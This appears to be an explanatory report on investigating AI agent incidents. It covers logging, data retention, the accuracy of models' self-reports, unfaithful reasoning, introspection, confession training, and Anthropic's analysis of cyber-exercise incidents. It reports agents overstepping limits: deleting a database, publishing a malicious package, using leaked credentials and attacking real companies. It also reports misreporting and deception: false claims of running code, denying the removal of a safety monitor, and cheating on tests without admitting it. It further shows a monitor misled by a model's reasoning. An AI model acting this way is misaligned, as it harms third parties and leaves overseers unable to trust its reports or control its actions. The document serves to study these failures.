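When Dubois and colleagues checked AI-assigned refusal labels against a researcher's, 99% matched. AI models did much worse at spotting the flawed airline tasks. GPT-5 caught 92% of the tasks that Kirgis and colleagues had judged flawed in their manual review, but it also flagged 12 of the 25 they had judged sound. Claude Sonnet 4.5 caught 96% and wrongly flagged 9. These figures may overstate the models' accuracy, because the human reviewers started from a list that AI models had helped to produce. It is simpler to judge whether an agent refused than whether a task was fair, and deciding who is to blame for an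 incident is usually more like judging fairness.

Low specificity matters more as the number of logs grows. Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts for cases in which its models had reached the open internet during tests, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. In a collection that size, a scanner that wrongly flagged 1% of harmless transcripts would produce nearly five million false alarms. Scanners also sometimes report content that isn't there, so Dubois and colleagues advise making them cite the passage they rely on. They also advise having people check a sample of the transcripts the scanner did not flag.

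To decide whether an agent cheated, an analyst also needs the agent's full instructions. Kirgis and colleagues point out that these may come partly from the test, partly from the scaffold and partly from the developer. Reassembling them can be difficult even for the people running the test.

### What a deployer can see

The bakery's agent might come from a small software company that pays to use a developer's model. That company is the deployer, and its log differs from the developer's most in what it records of the model's reasoning.

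Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in early 2025, returned its full reasoning to deployers, according to *Differences in thinking across model versions*, a guide from Amazon Web Services. Later Claude models do not, and Anthropic's current technical documentation, *Thinking*, lists no setting that returns the raw text. Deployers can request a summary written by a different model. By default, recent models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, return no readable reasoning. Asking a model to reproduce its reasoning in its answer may trigger a refusal.

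A deployer's log may therefore contain one model's paraphrase of another model's self-report. It may also contain summaries of progress updates, the short notes an agent writes to tell the person watching what it has just found and will do next. If the deployer has asked for summaries of the reasoning, Anthropic returns both kinds of summary in the same format, and the deployer cannot tell them apart. When a response breaks off, one of these entries may be the stock sentence "This part of the response was interrupted before it finished."

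The deployer does receive the full reasoning, but it is encrypted. The deployer's software sends it back with the next request, and Anthropic's servers decrypt it so that the model can continue where it left off. A deployer that saves the encrypted reasoning may have the original for every step but be unable to read any of it. In principle, an investigator could ask Anthropic to decrypt it. Some other systems give the deployer less. LiteLLM's *'Thinking' / 'Reasoning Content'*, a guide to software that connects programs to many models, lists the reasoning of OpenAI's older o1 and o3 models as stored on OpenAI's side.

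Developers also run automated filters over requests and answers. A deployer may learn that a filter blocked something, and perhaps in which category, but not how the filter scored the rest of the session. OpenAI keeps some classifier outputs in its own abuse-monitoring logs.

The developer's records are also incomplete. If the browser or command line runs on the deployer's machines, the developer receives only what the scaffold sends back to the model. Anthropic's *API and data retention* explains that screenshots and files from Claude's computer-use tool stay with the customer. Websites that the agent visits may keep request data under their own policies. In the bakery's case, investigators could need records from the model's developer, the software company and the directory to fully reconstruct what happened.

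### Why there may be no log

Those records may not last long. Logs of an agent's work can contain medical details, passwords or trade secrets, and storing them costs money. Developers' current terms vary widely:

| Service or arrangement | How long the developer keeps the content |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's interface for software developers, by default | Up to 30 days in abuse-monitoring logs, longer in some cases |
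| Conversations stored through OpenAI's interface | Until somebody deletes them |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and later versions | 30 days |
| Sessions that Anthropic's safety systems flag | Up to 2 years |
| Zero data retention, at either company | Not kept after the response, with exceptions |

Under a zero data retention contract, the developer does not store a customer's prompts or the model's responses once the model has answered. Banks and hospitals have obvious reasons to want this. Both companies make exceptions, such as when the law requires them to keep some data. Ezell and colleagues accept that these contracts may make a full investigation impossible, and suggest limiting who can have them.

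The contract doesn't affect any copy the deployer keeps, but it makes that copy much more important. If the software company behind the bakery's agent saved nothing, only the directory's records and the owner's memory remain.

Developers have a reason to keep logs, because some misuse and failures show up only across many interactions. *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (OpenAI, 2026) gives the example of an agent that continues to act after being told to stop. Anthropic went furthest by requiring 30 days' retention for its most capable models, and businesses objected. Willing's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (September 2026) reported that the company was backing away from the rule. But the replacement was not yet complete, and Anthropic's documentation still lists the requirement for those models, with exceptions only where the company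 expressly authorises them.

The replacements keep the log but change where it is stored. Anthropic is introducing an option for customers to keep the monitoring data in cloud storage that they control. Under OpenAI's version, automated systems examine related interactions and send OpenAI the category and severity of any alert, while the customer holds the content and decides whether to share it. An investigator would have to ask the customer for the transcript, even if the developer had raised the alarm.

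Logs can also lose detail during a run. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so in a long session the software may replace earlier steps with a summary, usually written by a model, in a process called compaction. It may also clear old tool results and reasoning to make room. If the deployer saves only the latest state of the conversation, rather than every step as it happens, its log will have a self-report in place of the original tool calls. In the bakery's case, the model might write only that the agent had updated the listing, and the directory's edit history would then be the only record of the phone number.

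## How accurate are models' reports of what they did and why?

If the bakery's owner asked the agent a week later what it had changed in the listing, the model would have no memory of the edits in a new session. Using a model does not alter its weights, the billions of numbers fixed in training, so last week's session left no trace in them. Unless the software supplies the old transcript or notes from it, the model can only describe what an agent in that position would probably have done, though it may do so in the first person and in convincing detail.

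### What a model has to go on

If the software supplies the transcript, the model can read it, just as a person or a different model could, but it might also have an advantage over those readers. To produce each word, a model passes all the text so far through many layers of calculation. The intermediate results, called activations, can hold information that isn't in the text, such as a word the model was about to write. Later steps can use the activations from earlier words. So when someone asks the model why it did something, its answer could in principle depend on whatever produced the action, as well as on the text.

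A model's activations depend only on its weights and the preceding text, so if the same model receives the complete transcript months later, it recreates them almost exactly. But if the software has left out the model's reasoning, or compaction has replaced it with a summary, the model has to explain an action without the text that led to it.

A model with a complete transcript can look up what it did, since that is mostly a matter of which tool calls it made. Explaining why it did it depends partly on the calculation that led to those actions, and the model has limited access to that calculation at best.

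### What did you do?

In July 2025 an agent on the coding platform Replit deleted a live database belonging to Jason Lemkin, a software investor. The agent admitted the deletion and called it a catastrophic failure. It also told Lemkin that he could not undo the damage with a rollback, which restores an earlier version. In posts collected by the AI Incident Database, Lemkin wrote that the agent claimed it had destroyed every version of the database. He tried the rollback anyway, and it worked. Fortune (2025) reported that he suspected the agent had either made up its answer or not known about the recovery options.

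The agent accurately reported what it had done but overstated the consequences. An investigator who expects models to err only in their own favour would have believed the overstatement.

OpenAI's o3 model, now long superseded, reported actions it had not taken. In April 2025 Transluce, a non-profit research lab, tested a pre-release version of o3 and found that it often claimed to have run code when it had no tool for doing so. When a user asked for a large prime number, o3 supplied one and claimed to have checked it with a program. The user pointed out that the number was not prime, and o3 attributed the mistake to a copying error. Transluce suggested several possible causes, including that OpenAI's system discarded the model's reasoning after each turn, so o3 could no longer read that reasoning when the user asked about it.

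False accounts can also grow as agents pass them on. AI Digest's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* follows a group of agents that emailed charities about a tool they had built. One charity, Heifer, replied only that it could not accept the request and that its selection procedure was complex. Claude Sonnet 4.5 told the other agents that Heifer had declined the tool but also "validated" it. Over dozens of emails, this became a claim that Heifer found the tool valuable, and then that Heifer had tested how fast it loaded, a test that another agent, running on o3, had done. The agents relied on one another's messages and on accounts from their own earlier work, so the error spread much as a copied mistake spreads through a patient's notes.

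In October 2026 an OpenAI agent falsely told a user that it had not removed its connection to a safety monitor. It had removed the connection while migrating a program, so that the code would match a reference version, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) identifies the model as GPT-6 Astra.

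The agent considered whether to keep the safeguard, then removed it, treating its routine coding instructions as permission. OpenAI has not established whether the agent was following instructions too eagerly or tending to evade monitoring, and says it has no satisfying explanation.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, lists 44 similar cases in *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, all of which involved agents clearly acting against their users' intentions. In 25 of them the agent both overstepped its task and engaged in some deception, and in five it took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. These counts don't measure how often agents deceive, because METR chose the cases it found most interesting from its own tests and otherwise relied mainly on what companies had published. But METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concluded that agents facing hard tasks "routinely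 took deceptive or overreaching actions" to finish them or appear to have finished them. None of the 44 cases involved an agent effectively erasing evidence from its transcripts or other logs, so the evidence against its account remained.

*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes tests in which models had to find a string of characters hidden in a simulated computer system without breaking certain rules. An AI monitor then searched the transcripts for cheating, such as looking up solutions online or attacking the test software. Every model cheated in some runs. When AISI asked the models about their conduct, they did not consistently acknowledge the cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time.

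Some models reported the action accurately but described it as allowed. AISI thinks genuine misunderstanding may explain some of these answers. A model can correctly describe what it did and still answer "no" when asked whether it cheated. An investigator will therefore learn more by asking about specific actions, just as epidemiologists set objective criteria for an exposure.

### Does the written reasoning contain the real reason?

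Models can describe their own methods wrongly even when they have no reason to deceive. In earlier research, Anthropic researchers traced how a Claude model added 36 and 59. One part of the calculation estimated the rough size of the sum while another worked out its last digit. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the standard school method of carrying the one. Its explanation resembled those in its training data more than its own calculation.

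Nobody knows the reason for most of a model's actions, so researchers create a known one. They ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a particular answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint very probably caused the switch. The researchers then check whether the model's written reasoning mentions the hint. The reasoning's sensitivity to this one cause is the share of these switches in which it mentions the hint.

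In an early version of this experiment, from 2023, the correct answer always came first in the prompt's worked examples. Models followed the pattern and chose the first option, but gave other reasons in their explanations. The best-known later version, by Anthropic researchers in 2025, used six kinds of hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints it had used about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 about 39%. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, also concludes that models acknowledge planted hints in only a minority of their reasoning texts.

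*Lie to Me* (2026) objects that these studies each tested only two to four models. They also used exam-style questions, which a capable model may be able to answer without much written reasoning.

Another test is whether a model's answer depends on its reasoning at all. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) examined reasoning from 16 models step by step, counting a step as necessary if the answer changed without it. For general-purpose models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus, fewer than 18% of steps were necessary. For OpenAI's o4-mini, which learned to reason through reinforcement learning (training that rewards successful answers), the figure was 74–88% on five of six tasks but 24% on medical questions. Writing out more reasoning did not guarantee that more of it was necessary. When Grok-4 classified the sentiment of a passage, only 1.4% of the steps in its reasoning mode were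 necessary, a smaller share than in its ordinary mode.

An unnecessary step can still be correct. For example, a model may solve an easy sum in a single pass and then write out correct working. A model may also need every step it writes and still leave out the hint that led it to reason that way. The step test therefore shows whether the answer depended on the written reasoning, and the hint test shows whether that reasoning left out a cause.

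Models rely more on written reasoning when tasks are harder. METR found that the most capable models at the companies it studied could not reason at length without writing the steps down. An agent planning a complicated data theft, for example, would probably have to write out much of the plan. Running a single forbidden command requires no plan, and AISI found that models often cheated without discussing the cheating in their reasoning. Claude Opus 4.7, which determines how much reasoning to write at each step, rarely wrote any for the action in question.

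### Can a model report its own internal state?

If a model's written reasoning leaves out a cause of its behavior, its activations might still contain that cause, and the model might report it when asked a follow-up question. This depends on introspection, the ability to report an internal state by drawing on the state itself.

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) tested whether Anthropic's Claude models could accurately report on their own internal states. Lindsey recorded a model's activations as it responded to a request about a word, for example "dust", and subtracted its average activations for other words. This left a pattern that represented dust. Lindsey then told the model that someone might inject a thought into it, added the pattern to its activations, and asked whether it noticed anything. The model succeeded only if it reported an injection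 before mentioning the word and then named the concept correctly.

Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best performers, succeeded in about 20% of trials at the most favourable settings. In 100 trials without an injection it never claimed to notice one, so its true rate of false alarms is probably below 3%. A positive report from this model was therefore good evidence of an injection. A denial was very weak evidence against one, because if half of all trials include an injection and the model detects a fifth of them, a denial lowers the probability of an injection only from 50% to about 44%.

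Performance also depended on the question. When Lindsey asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", without explaining the experiment, two of 50 answers suggested that the model had recognised the injected concept.

Another of Lindsey's experiments comes closer to asking an agent why it acted. Lindsey asked the model what word a sentence brought to mind, then replaced its answer with an unrelated word, such as "bread". When asked whether it had meant to say that, the model usually called it an accident. Lindsey then repeated the exchange, but injected the pattern for "bread" into the activations from before the answer. This time the model more often said it had meant to say "bread", and made up a reason for choosing it. Injecting the pattern after the answer did not have this effect.

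So the model used its earlier internal state as well as the text, which means it had real but limited access to that state. But the reason it gave was false, and an investigator could not have told this from reading the conversation.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, doubt that experiments of this kind show introspection in a strong sense. In Lindsey's first test, a model could succeed by detecting that something was odd, without recognising that the oddity was in its own activations. Singh and colleagues added trials in which they used the prompt to push the model towards a concept and left the activations untouched. Four models with downloadable weights often reported these as injections, even when told how to tell the two apart. The researchers could not run the test on the Claude models, because only Anthropic can alter their activations.

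They also re-examined studies in which models sorted examples into categories that researchers had derived from the models' activations. On one three-category task, Google's Gemma 3 27B was right 48% of the time, while a simple classifier given only two names from each prompt was right 57% of the time. If a classifier can do as well from the text alone, the model's success is not evidence that it examined its own activations.

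Other experiments suggest that models hold information they do not report. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) injected a state representing pain into a model. The state changed the model's behaviour and was still detectable at the point where the model formed its answer. Yet when questioned, the model reported the state no more often than in matched control conditions, apart from one excess of 2.2 percentage points. After training, it could name the state without error.

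*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) offers a possible explanation. It found a causal link between disturbed activations and a model's reports of them, but it also found that processing between the two regulates whether the information gets into the answer. Asking may also disturb the state, since *Don't Ask* (2026) found that requesting a numerical rating changed the state the model was supposed to rate.

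### Some accurate self-knowledge

Models can be accurate about their lasting tendencies. Lindsey describes a study by Betley and colleagues, who trained models to make risky choices without describing the choices as risky. When asked about their attitude to lotteries, the models described themselves as risk-seeking. Plunkett and colleagues trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to make choices using randomly generated weights for different features of the options. The models could report those weights fairly accurately without seeing any of their own choices, and they improved with practice. Because the weights were random, the models could not have inferred them from general knowledge about AI models.

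Binder and colleagues trained one model to predict its own behaviour and a second model to predict the first one's behaviour from the same data. The first model's predictions were more accurate. According to *Agentic Large Language Models*, this suggests that the first model used information unavailable from its behaviour alone. Song and colleagues reply that models are generally better at predicting models similar to themselves, and a model is most similar to itself.

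A report may also match an internal state without depending on it, an objection that *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models* (2026) takes from Morris and Plunkett. For example, a model that describes itself as a language model is correct because training taught it the phrase. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) therefore proposes checking whether the model uses some of the same internal machinery to make a decision and to report on it.

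Models' self-reports are much less accurate for behaviour that was not deliberately trained into them. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) gave models abstract descriptions of situations, asked how they would behave, and compared the answers with what they did. The average correlation was 0.04, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Asking which of two situations would be more likely to produce the behaviour raised the correlation to 0.22. Answers about AI assistants in general reached 0.16, so much of the models' limited accuracy may have come from general knowledge about assistants.

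### Training models to confess

In OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025), researchers tried to make self-reports more accurate by changing what training rewards. After a model answers, they instruct it to write a confession that lists the instructions it should have followed and assesses whether it followed each one. A separate model scores the confession for honesty alone. The score never affects the reward for the main answer, so training does not penalise the model for admitting that it broke a rule.

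In one example, a user asked for a letter that alternated between 12-word and 18-word sentences. The model wrote sentences of other lengths and labelled them "(12)" and "(18)", which could mislead a grader that did not count the words. In its confession, the model reported that the first sentence did not appear to have 12 words.

OpenAI also trained a model with a grader that was easy to fool. The model learned to exploit the grader in its main answers, but its confessions became more accurate, and eventually it admitted nearly all its failures. Admitting them was apparently the easiest way to score well. When confessions missed a failure, OpenAI says it was mostly because the instructions were ambiguous or the model had not noticed its mistake.

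OpenAI's headline figure is that the model broke instructions without confessing in 4.4% of runs, averaged across tests designed to provoke misbehaviour. The share of violations it failed to confess depends on how often it broke instructions. That share would be about 9% if it broke them in half of all runs, and 44% if it did so in a tenth.

The results for hallucination, where a model invents facts, allow a better calculation. *Teaching Models to Tell the Truth* gives the outcomes across five tests:

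| | Model confessed | Model did not confess |
|---|---|---|
| Model hallucinated | 39.2% | 2.9% |
| Model did not hallucinate | 11.0% | 42.2% |

The remaining 4.7% of runs fall outside these four outcomes. Sensitivity is 39.2 ÷ (39.2 + 2.9), or 93%, and specificity is 42.2 ÷ (42.2 + 11.0), or 79%.

The weak point of confessions is that many can be false. Suppose a developer uses them to monitor 10,000 runs, of which 100 contain a hallucination. At these rates, the model would confess in 93 of those 100 runs, but it would also confess falsely in about 2,050 of the 9,900 clean runs. Only about one confession in 23 would be true. The rates might well differ in ordinary use.

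This was a small experiment with one model, a version of GPT-5 Thinking. In 2026, newer models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, still did not reliably admit to cheating when AISI asked its ordinary questions.

### How models differ from patients

Some of these figures look much like those for human witnesses.

| Who reported what | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| British mothers of healthy children: influenza in pregnancy | 17.5% | 94.5% |
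| Danish hospital staff without cancer: night work | 80.6% | 83.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.1: an injected concept | about 20% | 100% in 100 trials |
| GPT-5 Thinking after confession training: hallucination | 93% | 79% |

Patients' and models' errors have different causes, however. A patient's memory forms at the time of the event and fades or changes over the years. A model loses the whole session when it ends, but can get the full text back if someone saved it. Even during a session, a model can fail to use text it still has access to. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that its models had become worse at remembering instructions over long runs, and that training them specifically for this helped.

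An investigator can test a model for recall bias by questioning copies of the same run after telling them different outcomes, whereas an epidemiologist cannot interview the same woman with and without a sick child. Starting from one saved transcript, the investigator could tell a thousand copies of the bakery's agent that the wrong phone number had cost the shop customers, tell another thousand that the edit had gone well, and ask them all why they had used the number. If 60% of the first group and 50% of the second claimed to have checked it, knowledge of the outcome would be changing the account, since chance alone would rarely produce a gap above about 4.5 percentage points in groups of this size. Anthropic questioned saved runs in a similar way after its 2026 incidents, though mainly to learn about the incidents themselves.

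Questioning many copies of a model shows how consistent their answers are and how much they depend on the question, but consistent answers can still be false. When a study interviews many mothers, their errors may partly cancel out because each mother relies on her own memory. Copies of a model share the same weights and transcript, so any false account that training has made likely will recur in most of them.

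Training can also distort a model's account, much as the wish to look good can distort a patient's. OpenAI says that some of its training data rewarded confident guesses more than admissions of uncertainty, and that a strong emphasis on users' preferences can make a model too agreeable. A model with both habits might claim a success it did not have, then accept blame for something it did not do when the user sounds annoyed. The false admission would be an example of what Sackett called "obsequiousness bias".

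*Strangers to Themselves* found that models underestimated how often they would behave harmfully by an average of 19 percentage points, and by 42 points on one set of tests. Most of this bias disappeared when the question was about AI assistants in general. In the Dutch abortion study, researchers could only infer why healthy women had underreported abortions, whereas a model's bias comes from a training process that its developer controls and could, in principle, document or change.

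Confession training is one attempt to make models' accounts more informative, but training can also make them less so. OpenAI aims never to grade models' written reasoning during training, but discovered that it had accidentally done so for some models. It found no clear sign that the reasoning had become less useful for monitoring, but expects that enough grading of this kind would make it less useful.

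## Can investigators rely on the reasoning recorded in a log?

A hospital record reduces recall bias if someone wrote it at the time, the writer didn't know the outcome, and its errors are unrelated to the outcome. The reasoning that a model writes during a run meets the first two conditions. Whether it meets the third became a practical question in 2026, when Anthropic based its explanation of an incident on a model's recorded reasoning and withdrew the explanation six weeks later.

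### A package on the real internet

Developers use capture-the-flag exercises to test how well their models can attack computer systems. The model must break into a machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text, the flag. Anthropic ran one of these exercises on Claude Mythos 5 in an environment that an outside firm, Irregular, had built. The prompt told the model that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but the connection was open because of a misunderstanding between the two companies.

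Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published on 30 July 2026, describes what followed. Mythos 5 found instructions telling a fictional company's staff to install a certain package from PyPI, the public repository for Python software. The package did not exist, so if the model published one under that name, the company's machines would install it. The model needed an email address to open a PyPI account, and a phone number to get the email address. It tried and failed to get money for a phone number, then found a free email provider that PyPI had not blocked. Fifteen real systems installed its malicious package before PyPI removed it. One of them, a security company's scanner, leaked login credentials, which the model used to get further into that company's systems.

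Early in the run the model wrote that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution". It then dismissed this concern, concluding that the environment was staged because it did not recognise the authorities that had issued the websites' security certificates and the clocks showed 2026. The certificates were genuine, and it was 2026. When scanners began installing the package, the model described them as scripted actors in the exercise.

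The July report covered two other incidents. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with a fictional target. An unreleased research model broke into a stranger's system after losing contact with its target, and stopped when it identified the system as real.

In July Anthropic took the recorded reasoning largely at face value. It reported that Mythos 5 had believed PyPI was part of the simulation, and it judged the incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, in which the model itself doesn't act as its developer intends. By 9 September, when it published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic thought the model's reasoning had been biased towards concluding that PyPI was simulated, despite considerable evidence against it. It regretted making strong claims about "what Claude believed based solely on what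 Claude said it believed".

The two reports agree on nearly everything Mythos 5 did but differ on why it did it, which affects what needs fixing. If the model was honestly mistaken, closing the internet connection removes most of the problem. If it tends to explain away evidence of harm, it may do so in other settings. Anthropic investigated the cause with four methods, two of which depend on the model's own words.

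### Reading the reasoning

Anthropic's researchers read each passage of reasoning alongside the action that followed, and used AI graders to classify how the model described incoming evidence. The model described the evidence as part of the simulation for 72% of actions, ignored the question of whether it was simulated or real for 27%, and clearly treated it as a sign of the real internet for about 1%.

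Those figures alone don't show whether the model was unreasonable, so the researchers gave separate copies of Mythos 5 the same tool outputs, one at a time and without the rest of the run, and asked whether each came from a real or a simulated system. The copies judged 79% of the outputs to be signs of a real system. The model could therefore recognise the evidence, but it hardly ever did so during the incident.

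The gap between 79% and 1% probably overstates the bias. The copies had to answer the question, whereas the original figure counts only what the model volunteered. The copies also lacked the context of an exercise with no internet access, which at first gave the original model a fair reason to expect a simulation. That became a poor reason as the run went on, since few exercises require a participant to hunt for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number. Mythos 5 never systematically tested its surroundings after it got online.

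The research model spent about 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) testing whether it was in a real system, and wrongly concluded that it was inside a sealed replica of the entire internet. It counted 31% of the evidence as signs of a real system, while a separate copy that saw the items one by one counted 66%. When the researchers replayed this stretch of the run, the model reached the same wrong conclusion 75% of the time. Someone reading the original log would have seen what looked like a careful inquiry.

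Anthropic could not establish a definite cause, but training may explain part of this. Many of the environments in which Anthropic trains its models are simulations, so a model may lean towards concluding that it is in one whenever it is unsure. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's reinforcement learning episodes, the model excused reckless or dishonest acts by reasoning, correctly, that the website or application was not real. The remark "this is simulated" may therefore be partly a habit, like the stock statement in emergency doctors' notes that all other systems were negative.

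### Asking follow-up questions

The researchers also cut the transcript at many points and added questions, as though someone had interrupted the run. The answers depended heavily on when they asked. Shortly after Mythos 5 committed to uploading the package, up to 88% of its answers acknowledged that its actions might affect real systems. That share fell to about 15% by action 250 and was close to zero around action 1,400, when the model published the package, even though evidence that the internet was real had been accumulating. After a later compaction, the share rose to about 40%. An investigator would therefore have reached opposite conclusions about whether the model saw a risk, depending on whether they asked when it chose the plan or only when it published the package.

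The model's answers also depended on who it was told would read them. It acknowledged possible harm in 13% of ordinary answers and in 27% when the researchers described the question as a private note that the operators would not see. Since the model had been on the real internet from about action 30, acknowledging possible harm was usually correct, so these percentages roughly measure the self-report's sensitivity. Even when told the note was private, the model gave the wrong answer nearly three times in four. Anthropic interprets the increase as a sign that the model suppresses such concerns when communicating with people, which would resemble impression management in patients. But the word "private" may also have hinted that the questioner expected a confession.

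A second comparison more closely resembles recall bias. Immediately after dangerous actions, the model acknowledged possible harm in 13% of answers, compared with 17% after other actions. This is the pattern of differential error, because the report's accuracy depends on what the model has just done. If an investigator used these answers to identify which actions had put real systems at risk, dangerous actions would look safer than the others, with an odds ratio of about 0.73, or (13/87) ÷ (17/83).

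Anthropic says neither effect is large, and calls the difference between 13% and 17% only weakly suggestive. Collecting more answers about the same actions would barely help, because answers about any one action tend to agree. The privacy effect need not distort a comparison between actions if investigators word the question the same way each time. For a single incident, the low sensitivity is a bigger problem than the four-point gap, since most answers were wrong after both kinds of action.

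Asking Mythos 5 to explain itself did not settle what it believed. When it conceded some chance of real harm, the researchers asked why it was continuing. In 56% of these cases it withdrew the concession and said the environment was certainly simulated. It stopped or limited what it was doing in only 7%. In one exchange it first put the probability that its target was real at 5%. When challenged, it called that figure a lazy hedge and lowered it to 1–2% or less.

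Opus 4.7, by contrast, became more accurate when questioned further. When asked whether it was authorised to access the real company's system, it said yes 75% of the time. When then asked who had authorised it, and whether that authorisation covered a real company's live system, it correctly conceded every time that it had no permission. Mythos 5's second answer was usually further from the truth than its first, so an investigator cannot assume that what a model says under pressure is more accurate.

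### Resampling from an edited transcript

To test an explanation by resampling, researchers return a model to an earlier point in a run, change one detail that the explanation depends on, and count how often the model's actions change. If Mythos 5 uploaded the package because it thought the internet was simulated, stronger signs that the internet was real should have stopped it. Because researchers make the change themselves, resampling is closer to a randomised experiment than to a case-control study.

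Anthropic's researchers chose action 58, when the model was still exploring, and action 67, when it was about to commit to the upload. They edited the output before each action to make the internet look more real or more fake, for example by adding certificate details, then let the model continue for five turns.

At action 67, signs of a real internet raised the share of runs in which the model wrote that its target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside its test environment stayed at about 45%. At action 58, it acted outside the test environment in 74% to 89% of runs, and neither kind of evidence had a significant effect. In one run, the model wrote that it seemed to be dealing with the real package index or a very complete simulation, and that it was "proceeding regardless".

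The researchers then added a line explicitly stating that the host was live on the public internet and not a replica. Uploads by the original route fell to zero, although in 22% of runs the model looked for a simulated way to upload the package. The model may have sincerely believed the host was a replica until it had proof otherwise, or it may have been indifferent and stopped only when it had no excuse left. The experiment is consistent with both explanations, but it does rule out the simpler one that the model would have stopped if it had thought real harm was likely.

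The same method gave different results for the other two models:

| Model | What its reasoning stated | What the researchers changed | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | The internet is simulated | Added signs that it is real | No clear change in actions |
| Mythos 5 | The internet is simulated | Stated outright that the host is real | Uploads by the original route fell to 0% |
| Research model | This is a real company, so stop | Replaced the company's name with a fictitious one | Stopping fell from 5.5% to 0% |
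| Research model | This is a real company, so stop | Inserted a statement in its reasoning that the situation is real | Stopping rose to 100% |
| Opus 4.7 | The company is real but part of the exercise | Added a record showing an established business | Actions against the company went from 69% to 67% |
| Opus 4.7 | The company is real but part of the exercise | Added a notice that access is not permitted | Actions against the company fell from 69% to 23% |

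Opus 4.7's recorded reasoning predicted its behaviour well. The model had written that the company was real, so further proof of that made no difference. It had also assumed that the company was a permitted target, so a notice that it was not stopped most of the activity. Mythos 5's recorded reasoning predicted the wrong result, and a reader could not have told from the two logs which one to trust.

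Written reasoning can affect what a model does. Inserting a single statement into the research model's reasoning about whether the situation was real changed its rate of stopping from 0% to 100%. Investigators therefore can't dismiss the reasoning as commentary, even when they doubt that it is complete.

These experiments also changed the interpretation of an event that the log had recorded correctly. In July Anthropic was somewhat encouraged that the research model, its most recent, had stopped by itself. But when the researchers resampled from that point, the model stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of runs. If it had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in every ten actions, it would have had about a two-in-three chance of stopping within 200 actions (1 − 0.945²⁰ ≈ 0.68). If its decisions are strongly correlated, it might have carried on indefinitely. Anthropic does not know which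 is more likely.

A model's earlier actions seem to have their own influence on what it does next. Near Mythos 5's harmful actions, the researchers inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. When the reminder was the last thing the model read, the model stopped immediately 90% of the time. This fell to 55% when one turn of the model's own activity followed the reminder, and to 40% when three turns did. The transcripts of the other two incidents showed the same pattern.

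That pull also limits what resampling can establish, since a model that resumes halfway through an attack may continue partly because the transcript already contains one. Edits can look artificial, and when a replay lasts several turns, another Claude model has to invent the tools' replies. The AI graders that classify the results also make mistakes. Anthropic has most confidence in comparisons between edited and unedited runs, for the same reason that equally incomplete hospital records can still give a fair comparison. Its absolute percentages need more caution.

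### Reading the activations

In the fourth method, Anthropic used two tools to look for signs of doubt in the model's activations. The template lens measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation before a given word. A natural language autoencoder turns activations into a descriptive paragraph.

Where Mythos 5 wrote that its environment was simulated, the template lens picked up words of uncertainty that the model had not written, such as "perhaps", at 11.6% of token positions, compared with 8.2% in matched text. The autoencoder gave a similar hint. For 44 of the 234 actions whose reasoning called the environment simulated, its description indicated that the environment was real.

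The researchers also applied the autoencoder to 2,430 follow-up answers in which the model said that its actions were harmless and its environment was simulated. In 103 of them, the autoencoder's descriptions consistently mentioned rationalising, with phrases such as "building a justification for continuing". Anthropic points out that this could be innocent, because the model was writing an argument for continuing and the tool may only have described that text.

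Autoencoders can also make things up, so their output is another machine-written account that needs checking. Anthropic treats these results as inconclusive by themselves. They agree with the results of the follow-up questions, which strengthens the evidence a little, but they don't show that Mythos 5 knew the internet was real and wrote otherwise.

### A monitor that believed the model

Anthropic says it trusts recorded reasoning and follow-up answers most, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. It is less sure of resampling and activation readings, which don't depend on a model's account of itself but are sensitive to technical choices and leave more room for interpretation. Experience is a sensible reason to start with the recorded reasoning. But Anthropic had plenty of experience in July, and the case against its first explanation came from comparing the model's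 statements with one another, with the evidence, and with what the model did when that evidence changed.

A test of Anthropic's monitoring shows how recorded reasoning can mislead a reader who lacks such comparisons. The company uses an AI model to review transcripts after the fact and flag sabotage or unusual recklessness. Given the full Mythos 5 transcript, this monitor flagged about 1% of the actions, because the model's reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated and the activity as permitted. When the researchers removed the reasoning and left only the user's messages, the tool calls and their results, the monitor flagged about 50%.

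The research model's transcript gave the opposite result, which weakens the case for relying on the captured events alone. There the monitor raised the alarm only because the model's reasoning mentioned the harm. Without the reasoning, the messages, tool calls and results did not trigger it, perhaps because they did not make clear that anyone had been harmed. If reasoning had been removed from every log, the monitor would have caught one incident and missed the other. A monitor could instead read each transcript twice, with and without the reasoning, and look more closely when the results differ.

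### The UK replay

On 28 July 2026, two days before Anthropic's first report, security staff at UK AISI noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The institute's *Incident Report*, published the following week, traced the traffic to a hacking exercise run 122 times with seven models. The institute counted 19 actions against real people or organisations, spread across ten of those runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

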